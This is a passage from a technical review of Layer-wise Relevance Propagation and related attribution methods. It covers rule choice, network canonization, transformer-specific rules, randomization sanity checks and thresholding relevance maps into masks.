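LRP-0 scores clearly higher than the positive-only rule on Pascal VOC and clearly lower on ImageNet. This reversal also appears without the adjustment for box size. LRP-0 then puts 48.0% of the positive relevance in the box on Pascal VOC, against 40.3% for the positive-only rule, and 63.2% on ImageNet, against 69.9%.

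Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on ImageNet to network depth. LRP-0 becomes noisier as networks get deeper, and by their count VGG-16 has 21 layers and CaffeNet 13. They say the positive-only rule does poorly on Pascal VOC because it also highlights objects of other classes in the photographs, as with the dog and the cat, and these objects can lie outside the box. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them because the network and the dataset changed together. Running both networks on both datasets would help.

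The measure may also favour some rules, because it ignores negative relevance. Suppose the box in the three-pixel example contains pixels 1 and 2. LRP-0 gives (5, −4, 2), so 5 of the 7 units of positive relevance (71%) lie in the box. The positive-only rule gives (1, 0, 2), so only 1 of the 3 units (33%) lies in the box. The net relevance in the box is 1 out of 3 under both rules, but LRP-0 scores higher because the measure counts the 5 at pixel 1 and ignores the −4 at pixel 2 that offsets most of it.

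On Pascal VOC, even the weakest composite (scoring 2.475, with alpha 2, beta 1 and no flat rule) beat the best uniform rule that Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested. On ImageNet, the composites' lead is smaller and depends on the weighting. Without the adjustment for box size, the positive-only rule beats the composite with alpha 1, beta 0, by 69.9% to 69.0%. On Pascal VOC, adding the flat rule at the input raised the score of the composite with alpha 2 from 2.475 to 2.716 but lowered that of the one with alpha 1 from 2.664 to 2.598.

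### Equivalent networks with different maps

The same rule can produce different maps for two networks that return identical outputs for every image. A method is implementation-invariant if it always gives such networks the same map. Gradients have this property, but LRP in general does not, because it depends on the individual steps of the calculation.

Batch normalization is the standard example. Once training has finished, this step multiplies each value by one fixed number and adds another. A convolution followed by batch normalization is therefore equivalent to a single convolution with adjusted weights. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the adjustment as

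$$w_{\text{new}} = s\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = s\,(b - \mu) + b_{\text{BN}}, \qquad s = \frac{w_{\text{BN}}}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of the convolution, $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance that batch normalization stored during training, $w_{\text{BN}}$ and $b_{\text{BN}}$ are its learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Replacing the two layers with the single one is a form of canonization.

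Merging batch normalization into the convolution can change the map. Suppose batch normalization adds 1 to the total of the hidden neuron with contributions of +5 and −4, giving 2, and the neuron receives a relevance of 2. If the layers stay separate, the positive-only rule first divides this relevance equally between the convolution's output of 1 and the added 1. The convolution then passes its share of 1 to pixel 1. If the layers are merged, the rule divides the relevance in proportion to pixel 1's contribution of 5 and the bias of 1, so pixel 1 receives five sixths of it, or 1.67.

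LRP-0, with the bias in the denominator, gives 5 and −4 for both networks because it equals gradient times input and their gradients are the same. Canonization therefore matters most for rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently. Most composites use these rules in their convolutional layers.

Merging batch normalization into a convolution is harder in some architectures. In DenseNet, a ReLU sits between the normalization and the convolution that follows, and each block receives the outputs of many earlier blocks. Pahde and colleagues first swap the normalization and the ReLU, which requires a modified ReLU with a different threshold, and then merge the normalization into the convolution.

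The effects on real networks range from negligible to very large. Pahde and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions and records how far the class score falls. Canonization doubled the faithfulness score of the positive-only rule on DenseNet-121, from 0.15 to 0.31, but left it at 0.29 on ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0, it lowered the faithfulness score of a composite with alpha 2, beta 1 from 0.29 to 0.20. Pahde and colleagues suspect that this composite suits EfficientNet poorly even without canonization.

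Without canonization, many of DenseNet's maps concentrate on small groups of pixels, which an analyst looking for relevance patches could easily mistake for precise evidence. The low deletion scores suggest that these groups do not represent what the network uses. Canonization also made the maps much more stable under small changes to the image. For the positive-only rule, the average sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.17.

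Canonization can also help one rule and hurt another on the same network. On a network that answers simple questions about images of geometric objects, it raised the share of relevance on the correct object from 0.75 to 0.83 for a composite, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.70 for the positive-only rule. A report that gives the rule but not whether the network was canonized therefore leaves out a choice that can matter as much as the rule.

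### A different best setting for each measure

Two measures of localization can rank the same rules differently. Pahde and colleagues canonized VGG-16, then compared a composite based on alpha 2, beta 1 with one that combines epsilon and the positive-only rule. The alpha 2, beta 1 composite put more of the total relevance inside the object's box (0.77 against 0.71). But when they selected as many top-scoring pixels as the box contains, a smaller share of that composite's pixels fell inside (0.67 against 0.71).

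To see how this can happen, suppose a box contains four pixels. In one map, one of these pixels holds 80% of the relevance, and the next three pixels in the ranking lie outside the box. In another map, each of the four holds 17.5%, and the remaining 30% is spread thinly outside. The first map has more relevance in the box (80% against 70%), but only one of its top four pixels is there, compared with all four in the second.

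The maps with alpha 2, beta 1 were indeed sparser, with a sparseness of 0.84 compared with 0.62, so this is a likely explanation. This matters to anyone who turns a map into a mask, because a mask keeps the locations of the top pixels but discards their relevance values. A rule that scores higher on relevance mass may therefore produce a worse mask.

Pahde and colleagues also searched for good gamma values on VGG-13. They divided the layers into four groups (early, middle and late convolutional layers, and fully connected layers) and tried six values of gamma from 0 to 10 in each. This gives $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations, or 2,592 when each is tested with and without canonization. They scored the maps on faithfulness, localization, sparseness, stability under small input changes, and how much the map changes when it is computed for another class.

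Gamma in the early layers almost entirely determined how stable the map was under small input changes, while gamma in the fully connected layers had the largest effect on how much the map changed with the class. The early-layer gamma that gave the most faithful maps depended strongly on whether the network had been canonized, so an analyst who tunes gamma before canonizing could end up with a poor setting.

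Faithfulness, localization and sparseness were all better with a high gamma in the early layers, which reduces noise. The best combination of gammas otherwise differed by measure, and these combinations produced visibly different maps of the same photographs. The published curves hide some of the variation because each one fixes gamma in one group of layers and averages over all settings of the others. A gamma that works well on average may therefore work badly in a particular combination.

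An analyst who reports an "optimized" LRP map therefore has to say which measure the search optimized. The results give some support to the usual advice to treat layers differently depending on their position, at least for using a high gamma near the input of networks like VGG-13.

### Gamma and beta on newer networks

The largest gamma in that search was 10, which can be far too small for other architectures. In the supplement to their analysis of LRP, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, Binder and colleagues compare settings on ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the vision transformer SwinV2-Tiny, using a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They found that faithfulness on these networks deteriorates when gamma is too low or beta is too high. For SwinV2-Tiny, they give a gamma of 10 as an example of too low and 1,000 as an example of appropriate.

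A low gamma can fail because the denominator of the rule comes close to zero. Consider a neuron with one contribution of +4 and one of −5. A ReLU would switch it off, but many newer networks use smoother activation functions that let some of its negative total through. In the version of the rule that Binder and colleagues analyse, gamma boosts positive contributions, so the denominator is

$$4(1+\gamma) - 5 = 4\gamma - 1,$$

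which is zero at $\gamma = 0.25$. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the inputs receive 26 and −25 times the neuron's relevance, and at $\gamma = 0.2$ they receive −24 and 25 times, with the signs reversed. The shares add up to 1 in both cases, so a conservation check would not catch the problem. At $\gamma = 10$ they are a harmless 1.13 and −0.13.

Binder and colleagues give a condition on gamma that keeps the denominator safely away from zero. For this neuron, gamma must be above about 1.56. But the condition has to hold for every neuron with positive contributions, so the neurons with the strongest cancellation determine how large gamma must be for the whole network. Binder and colleagues did not check whether the values in their main experiments, 100 and 1,000, satisfy the condition.

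At a gamma of 1,000, the example neuron's negative input gets only about −0.1% of the neuron's relevance, so the gamma rule is almost identical to the positive-only rule. At a gamma of 0.25, the rule still keeps much of the negative evidence in a typical ReLU network.

Beta causes trouble in a different way. Each layer multiplies the positive shares by $1 + \beta$ and the negative shares by $-\beta$, so large scores of opposite sign can build up even though their sum stays the same. In Binder and colleagues' bounds, the maximum total of the positive scores grows fourfold with each layer when beta is 1 but never exceeds the starting relevance when beta is 0. These bounds describe worst cases, and a beta of 1 did well in several of the tests above. But they explain why a moderate beta can help a shallow network, while a larger beta or a deeper network produces a map dominated by scores that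 cancel.

### Normalization and attention

Changing gamma is not enough to adapt the propagation rules to transformers. These networks divide the input into tokens (words or parts of words in text, square tiles in images) and use attention to exchange information between them. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) identifies three operations that the standard rules do not handle properly: layer normalization, the multiplication of two computed quantities, and the softmax inside attention.

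Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. It recalculates both statistics for every input, so it can't be merged into the weights the way batch normalization can, which uses fixed numbers after training. It can also reduce gradients to zero. The values 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. So do 6 and 2, or any other pair in which the first value is larger. Small changes to the inputs therefore have no effect, and gradient times input gives both inputs zero relevance.

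With more than two inputs, individual scores can be nonzero, but they still sum to zero because doubling every input leaves the output unchanged. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". The usual remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. The first output in the example is then $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1$, so the inputs get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1.

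Attention poses a different problem. The output for token $j$ is a weighted average of values from all tokens,

$$O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i,$$

and both the attention weights $A$ and the values $V$ depend on the input. The rules for ordinary layers assume that one of the two factors is a fixed weight. If both vary, gradient times input counts the result twice. For the product $3 \times 4 = 12$, it assigns 12 to each factor, for a total of 24.

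According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, some early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the fully connected blocks between them. Achtibat and colleagues report that other early versions were numerically unstable at the softmax and failed to conserve relevance in matrix multiplications. A later version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. This is stable, but it ignores why the model attended to one token instead of another.

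AttnLRP includes that decision by sending half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. The second half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys, from which the model calculates its attention. AttnLRP approximates the softmax as a linear function around its current inputs. Achtibat and colleagues report that the method is more faithful than the alternatives they tested on several language models and vision transformers.

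When a rule divides relevance equally between two factors, the map depends on the order of multiplication. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show this in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network calculates $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the factor 4 receives half of the 24 and the other two split the rest, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it calculates $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, the scores are (12, 6, 6). The function is the same in both cases, and a test that sets one factor at a time to zero gives each factor 24, because the whole output disappears.

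You et al. found the same effect in a small attention network without a softmax that recognises handwritten digits. When they computed its matrix products in two different orders with the same weights, the two AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither map correlated much with the effect of removing single pixels (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, gave identical maps for both orders, but its correlation with the removal effects was −0.37, so implementation invariance alone does not guarantee a faithful map.

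A standard transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, so one cannot simply reorder them. In this case, You et al. suspect that the linear approximation of the softmax causes the problem. The approximation describes small changes to the attention logits, but removing a token can change the attention weights drastically.

On the language model BERT, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax. On short film reviews from the SST dataset, CP-LRP agreed much better with the effect of removing single tokens (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP). Switching off the softmax rule in the middle and later layers brought the largest gains. But AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens whose joint removal lowers the model's score the most. When they removed the most relevant tokens first, AttnLRP's result was 0.05, against 0.22 for CP-LRP (lower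 is better). On longer reviews from the IMDB dataset, CP-LRP did slightly better on both tests.

The tests can disagree on SST without either being wrong. Removing a single token misses evidence that other tokens repeat, just as removing one of two boats from a photograph may not affect the prediction. Which transformer rule is better therefore depends on whether the analyst wants the effect of a single token or of a group. A relevance patch that covers several tiles of an image is a group, so AttnLRP's result on joint removal is more relevant, though this experiment used text.

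### Relevance for position

Attention alone ignores token order, so transformers also need information about position. One common approach adds a position vector $P$ to the vector $E$ that represents a token's content. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers lose the relevance that belongs to $P$, which breaks conservation. If one component of $E$ is 3, the matching component of $P$ is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 4, then the content should receive 3 and the position 1.

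The method uses the epsilon rule to assign the missing share of relevance to position, then adds it back to the token's score. Many recent models rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these models, the method collects positional relevance from each layer separately.

Positional relevance changes the shape of the patches. In example maps from DeiT, a vision transformer, AttnLRP highlights a few scattered tiles, while positional relevance spreads over most of the object. Combining the two increased the overlap between the thresholded map and the object by 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points across all three sizes of DeiT.

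The deletion tests gave less clear results. When Bakish and colleagues removed the least relevant parts of the image first, the new maps did better for every model size, by an average of 4 points for the predicted class. When they removed the most relevant parts first, the new maps did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. The new maps may therefore cover more of the important area without consistently being better at identifying the most important tiles.

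Some of the improvement may also have little to do with position. In the last step, the method adds up only the positive scores, so the final map no longer conserves relevance, although conservation was the argument for including position. This step seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment on the language model LLaMA-2 7B, the method did better than AttnLRP on all four measures when it kept the positive scores from each layer separately, but worse on three of them when it didn't. The experiments therefore support the whole procedure more than they support the claim that missing positional relevance was the main fault of earlier maps.

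### Which parts of a language model look important

Researchers can also test rules inside a network, where they can measure a component's effect directly. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from another prompt, and record how the output changes. This is accurate but slow, because every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. RelP, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

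They compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts, built from templates such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to". The model should continue with "Anna", and the second prompt in each pair swaps the roles of the two names. The table shows how well the gradient and LRP estimates, in that order, correlate with activation patching for four of the eight models. The residual stream is the running total to which each block adds its output. The MLP blocks are the fully connected parts of the model.

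| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

Because the gradient estimate had a correlation of only 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, a researcher who used it to choose which of them to study would have done about as well by choosing at random. With LRP coefficients, the same calculation came close to the measured effects. The gradient estimate did better than LRP in only one of 24 comparisons across the eight models, on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, and by a small margin.

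The improvement is surprisingly large given how little Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed. They used LRP-0 for the linear layers, which is equivalent to gradient times input, and no special rule for attention. The whole difference comes from how they treated layer normalization, activation functions and, in the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, the multiplication of two signals in gates. For normalization, they held the standard deviation constant, as in the example with 3 and 1. In these language models, treating a few nonlinear steps differently was enough to change which components appeared important, even though the rule for the weights stayed the same.

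The evidence covers one simple task with fixed sentence templates, and the estimates were clearly weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched the small model Pythia-70M for the internal features that make verbs agree with their subjects. RelP found feature sets about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten steps.

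## Rules that respond weakly to the class or the model's weights

A relevance patch can be stable merely because its propagation rule highlights much the same region whichever class the analyst explains, as alpha-beta did for the dog and the cat, and whatever the later layers have learned. An edge detector is the extreme case, because it marks outlines from the image alone and its patches never change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge maps with attribution maps for the image classifier Inception v3 and found that some of the attribution maps looked strikingly like the edge maps.

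### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If a map explains what a network has learned, randomizing the learned weights should change the map. The parameter randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues checks this in four steps.

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again with the same method.
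3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. Inception v3 took 17 steps, one for each block of layers.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They used several measures for the last step, including the Spearman correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical maps. A variant of the test randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it cannot explain the real relationship between images and labels.

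Plain gradients passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed whichever layers were randomized. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later reported that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical when early layers were randomized. In their own runs, however, the maps still stayed the same when they randomized the last layer.

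For gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, the effect of randomizing the weights depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. The correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The two differ because a pixel with a large value tends to get a large score, positive or negative, even when the gradient is random. An analyst who takes absolute values before thresholding may therefore find similar patches in a trained network and a random one.

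### Why positive-only maps converge

Sixt and colleagues ran the test on a wider set of methods, including the positive-only rule, and gave a mathematical reason why so many of them fail. One can write each step of LRP as a matrix, so that the map is a product:

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, R^{(n)}.$$

Here $R^{(n)}$ is the relevance at the output and $R^{(0)}$ is the relevance of the pixels. Each column of $Z_l$ lists the shares that one neuron passes to its inputs. Under the positive-only rule, no share is negative, and each column sums to 1.

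Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to input 1 and 30% to input 2, and the second passes 40% and 60%. Let class A start with all its relevance on the first neuron and class B with all of it on the second. Their maps quickly become almost identical:

| Layers passed | Class A: inputs 1 and 2 | Class B: inputs 1 and 2 |
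|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer mixes the two streams of relevance, and without negative shares, later layers cannot separate them. After five layers, the columns of the matrix product are nearly the same. In the limit they are exact multiples of each other, so the product has rank one. A rank-one matrix maps any starting relevance to the same pattern, changing only its scale or sign, and normalization then removes the scale.

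The top layer's weights lose their influence in the same way. If random weights made the first neuron in that layer pass on 10% and 90% instead of 70% and 30%, the map for class A would change only from (0.572, 0.428) to (0.568, 0.432).

Negative shares can prevent this. With the columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which also sum to 1, class A ends up with (122, −121) after five layers and class B with (−121, 122). The two maps are easy to tell apart, but their scores are huge and nearly cancel. Choosing a rule thus involves a trade-off between maps that barely depend on the class and noisy maps. According to Sixt and colleagues, alpha-beta stops converging when alpha and beta are large enough, but its maps are then rather noisy.

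The theorem covers any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only when the corresponding neurons share no inputs. Fully connected layers therefore meet the condition, but neurons in a convolutional layer that cover distant parts of the image share no inputs, so convergence there is local at first. Later layers can still determine how much relevance each part of the image receives, but they have less and less influence on the pattern within it.

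The theorem describes an infinite product, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how far real networks converge. They propagated two random sets of relevance scores backwards from a late layer and compared the results by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match exactly. They used 200 images, with five random sets for each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Every method reached a similarity of at least 0.99 except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the image with a reference image. The alpha 2, beta 1 rule reached this level although its matrices contain negative entries. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when the researchers removed this interaction, it converged too.

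They also explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The converging methods gave almost identical maps for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one photograph, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were practically the same. After both maps were scaled from 0 to 1, the sum of their absolute differences (the L1 norm) was 0.000371.

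Composites solve part of the problem. On VGG-16, using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers made the maps respond to random weights, but this mostly changed the brightness of each area, while the details inside stayed similar. On ResNet-50, composites did not prevent convergence across the whole image. That network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a grid of 7 × 7 positions, so a few of them are enough to mix relevance from the whole image. A patch from a composite may therefore correctly show which of two animals supports the class, even if its exact outline depends little on the later layers.

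### How much should a faithful map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by the randomization test. They agree that changing the parameters should change the explanation, but dispute how large the change should be. They start from the finding that Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP do poorly under randomization but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test. The deletion test used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with a blurred copy. In the supplement, they report the same advantage for LRP over the gradient methods on 5,000 MSCOCO images, where one photograph can show several classes.

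One explanation is that the test rewards noise. Imagine a method that ignores the network and returns fresh random numbers each time. Its maps before and after randomization have nothing in common, so it passes perfectly. SSIM contains a factor that depends on the covariance of the two maps, and when this covariance is zero, its expected absolute value is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

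where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the maps and $C_2$ is a small constant. With variances of 0.05 and a typical constant of 0.0009, this comes to about 0.009. Binder and colleagues prove that Spearman correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them to pass.

The other explanation concerns the network itself. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomized the layers above it with five seeds, and computed the maps with a composite that uses the gamma rule in the convolutional layers. Hats, finger contours and the outline of a fish kept their relevance, while the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant.

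Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of inputs to a neuron is at least $K$ times as strong as another, and the weights are random with a mean of zero. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right),$$

where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of strong and weak inputs. With $K = 10$ and equally large groups, this is about 3%. It rises to 25% if there are a hundred weak inputs for each strong one, so the argument is most persuasive for layers in which the weak inputs do not greatly outnumber the strong ones.

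A network with skip connections can produce similar outputs even after a layer's weights are randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after were significantly correlated, because the skip connection carried much of the signal past the random weights. A faithful map of that network should therefore hardly change. They conclude that the test can detect whether randomization affects a map at all, but cannot rank two methods that both pass.

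This is a good argument against rankings by SSIM. It is a weaker defence of the positive-only rule, since neither the matrix argument nor the comparison of two classes relies on randomizing weights. The comparison uses one trained network, whose outputs for the two classes differ. One would expect some overlap between the maps, but hardly a near-perfect match when a photograph shows both animals. Good deletion scores do not rule out this problem. Blurring everything that the lower layers respond to will lower the score of almost any class, so a map can do well in a deletion test without showing what distinguishes one class from another.

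The choice of images also matters. If a photograph shows a single object, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it because nothing else stands out. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore builds images that contain several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one model to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. On these tasks, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random model. So some failures in the original test may come from the task rather than the method.

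### Newer tests and explanations

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomizes the network from the bottom up so that no trained features remain below the random layers. As the noise argument predicts, the gradient methods did worse, while the positive-only rule and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same as before. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless a lot of noise remains after averaging, noise explains only a small part of the gap.

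Their "efficient" version replaces the comparison between maps with a comparison of their entropy, which measures how evenly a map's scores spread over the bins of a histogram. The result is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network is randomized, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. None of the ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. This version is not very useful for relevance patches, because a histogram does not record where the scores are. If a patch moved from the dog to the cat and kept the same scores, the result would be zero.

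Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a different explanation for the insensitivity. A ReLU neuron is active only if its weights point roughly in the same direction as its input. Rules that filter out negative terms add up the weights of active neurons, and with many random neurons this sum resembles the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a random network with one hidden layer. In their VGG-16 examples, the random network's maps resembled the whole photograph, while the trained network's maps lost background such as leaves and kept the edges of the bird. The maps therefore contain some information about what the network has learned.

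Zheng and colleagues tested their account against both earlier ones. To test the rank-one argument, they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, which left only 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, so some changes to the upper layers do affect them. This contradicts the rank-one argument less than Zheng and colleagues suggest, because deleting most weights can leave neurons with no inputs in common, a case the theorem excludes.

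A more informative experiment propagated relevance back from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed when relevance started in the lower layers, but when it started in the higher layers, both resembled the input to the same degree. Strong activations therefore cannot fully explain the insensitivity. A rank-one product would have the same effect, because it returns the same pattern for any starting relevance.

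In their 2025 analysis of LRP, Binder and colleagues proposed as another reason that the bounds on alpha-beta scores do not depend on the size of the weights. For example, doubling all the weights of a layer without biases leaves every share unchanged. This explains why the scores keep a similar range under random weights, but not why they stay in the same places.

Researchers still use the original test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to models that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer whose maps changed a lot under randomization. The latter paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but low similarity isn't enough to show this, because random noise would produce it too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists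 failed sanity checks as the typical problem with methods that modify the backward pass.

### Checking a patch

The simplest check is to explain a second class with the same configuration and see whether the patch moves, which takes only one more backward pass. The best images show objects of both classes in different places. If none are available, the analyst can place two images side by side. If the image shows only one object, a patch that stays in place is hard to interpret, since "terrier" and "spaniel" may well depend on the same part of a dog.

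The analyst should compare the signed maps before the patches. Under the positive-only rule, a class with a negative logit produces a map with only negative scores. If the configuration sets these to zero, the patch disappears and the map seems to have passed the sensitivity check, even if its pattern is exactly the same apart from sign. To account for such reversals, Sixt and colleagues compared each map with both the original and its inverted copy and reported the higher similarity.

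The second check is to compute the map for a randomized copy of the network. Randomizing only the last layer tests whether the patch depends on the weights that separate the classes, and randomizing every layer tests whether it depends on training at all. It makes sense to use several random seeds and confirm that the output has changed, particularly in networks with skip connections. Binder and colleagues also recommend dividing each map by the square root of its mean squared score instead of by its maximum. A single extreme pixel can change the maximum and rescale the whole map, which could make a patch shrink or vanish under a fixed threshold even though its scores before scaling are the same.

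If the patch stays in place when the map is computed for a second class that is visible elsewhere in the image, it is not evidence for the first class in particular. If it stays in place when all the network's weights are randomized, it probably reflects the image and the architecture more than anything the network learned. In either case, the network may still use the region. Sixt and colleagues note that such maps may be adequate for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features can be enough to predict it and there is little conflicting evidence.

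A patch that moves when the class or the weights change meets only a minimum requirement, because noise can move too. Some methods also create a difference between classes by subtracting one map from another. In the five-layer example, subtracting the map for class B from the map for class A leaves about +0.002 and −0.002. Normalization turns these into +1 and −1, which look like strong evidence for one input and against the other, although the two original maps were almost identical.

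## Turning a map into a mask: the choice of threshold

Even a map that responds to the class and to the trained weights has no patch boundaries until the analyst applies a threshold. Each common type of threshold fixes some property of the mask in advance, such as its area, so that property is not evidence about the model.

### Fractions, percentiles and shares

A fraction of the maximum keeps pixel $p$ if its score $R_p$ satisfies

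$$R_p \ge t \cdot \max_q R_q.$$

*Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023), for example, uses $t = 0.5$ to compare what classifiers trained at different image resolutions rely on. Its maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients.

A percentile threshold keeps the pixels above a certain position in the ranking. With the $N$ scores in ascending order, $h_{(1)} \le \dots \le h_{(N)}$, the condition used by Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, is

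$$R_p \ge h_{(\lceil \alpha N/100 \rceil)},$$

so $\alpha = 90$ keeps roughly the top tenth. A top-k threshold does the same with a number of pixels instead of a percentage.

The third option is to keep the smallest set of pixels that holds a given share $m$ of the positive relevance. With the positive scores in descending order, $r_{(1)} \ge r_{(2)} \ge \dots$, this means keeping the first $k$ pixels, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

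$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{(i)} \ge m \sum_p \max(R_p, 0).$$

Suppose six pixels have scores of 10, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. A threshold at half the maximum keeps the three pixels that score at least 5. Keeping the top third of pixels leaves two. Keeping the highest-scoring pixels until they hold half the total relevance also leaves two, because the scores sum to 30 and the first two sum to 16. If the top score alone rises to 30, half the maximum becomes 15 and that threshold keeps one pixel. The top third is still two pixels. Half the total relevance is now 25, so that rule keeps only the first pixel.

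When the threshold is half the maximum, the pixels scoring 6 and 5 drop out of the mask only because a different pixel became brighter. Each pixel in the mask must score at least half as much as the brightest one. Any map with a positive score produces a mask, however weak or noisy the map, so the existence of a patch is not evidence of strong relevance.

A percentile threshold fixes the mask's area, so it cannot show that one model focuses more narrowly than another. Even unrelated masks can also overlap by chance. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) cuts each Grad-CAM map at its median and compares the focus regions of two models by their intersection over union (IoU), the area the masks share divided by the area they cover together. Two unrelated masks that each cover half the image share a quarter of it on average and together cover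 three quarters, which gives an IoU of about 0.33. If each mask covered only the top tenth of the image by attribution, the IoU would be about 0.05.

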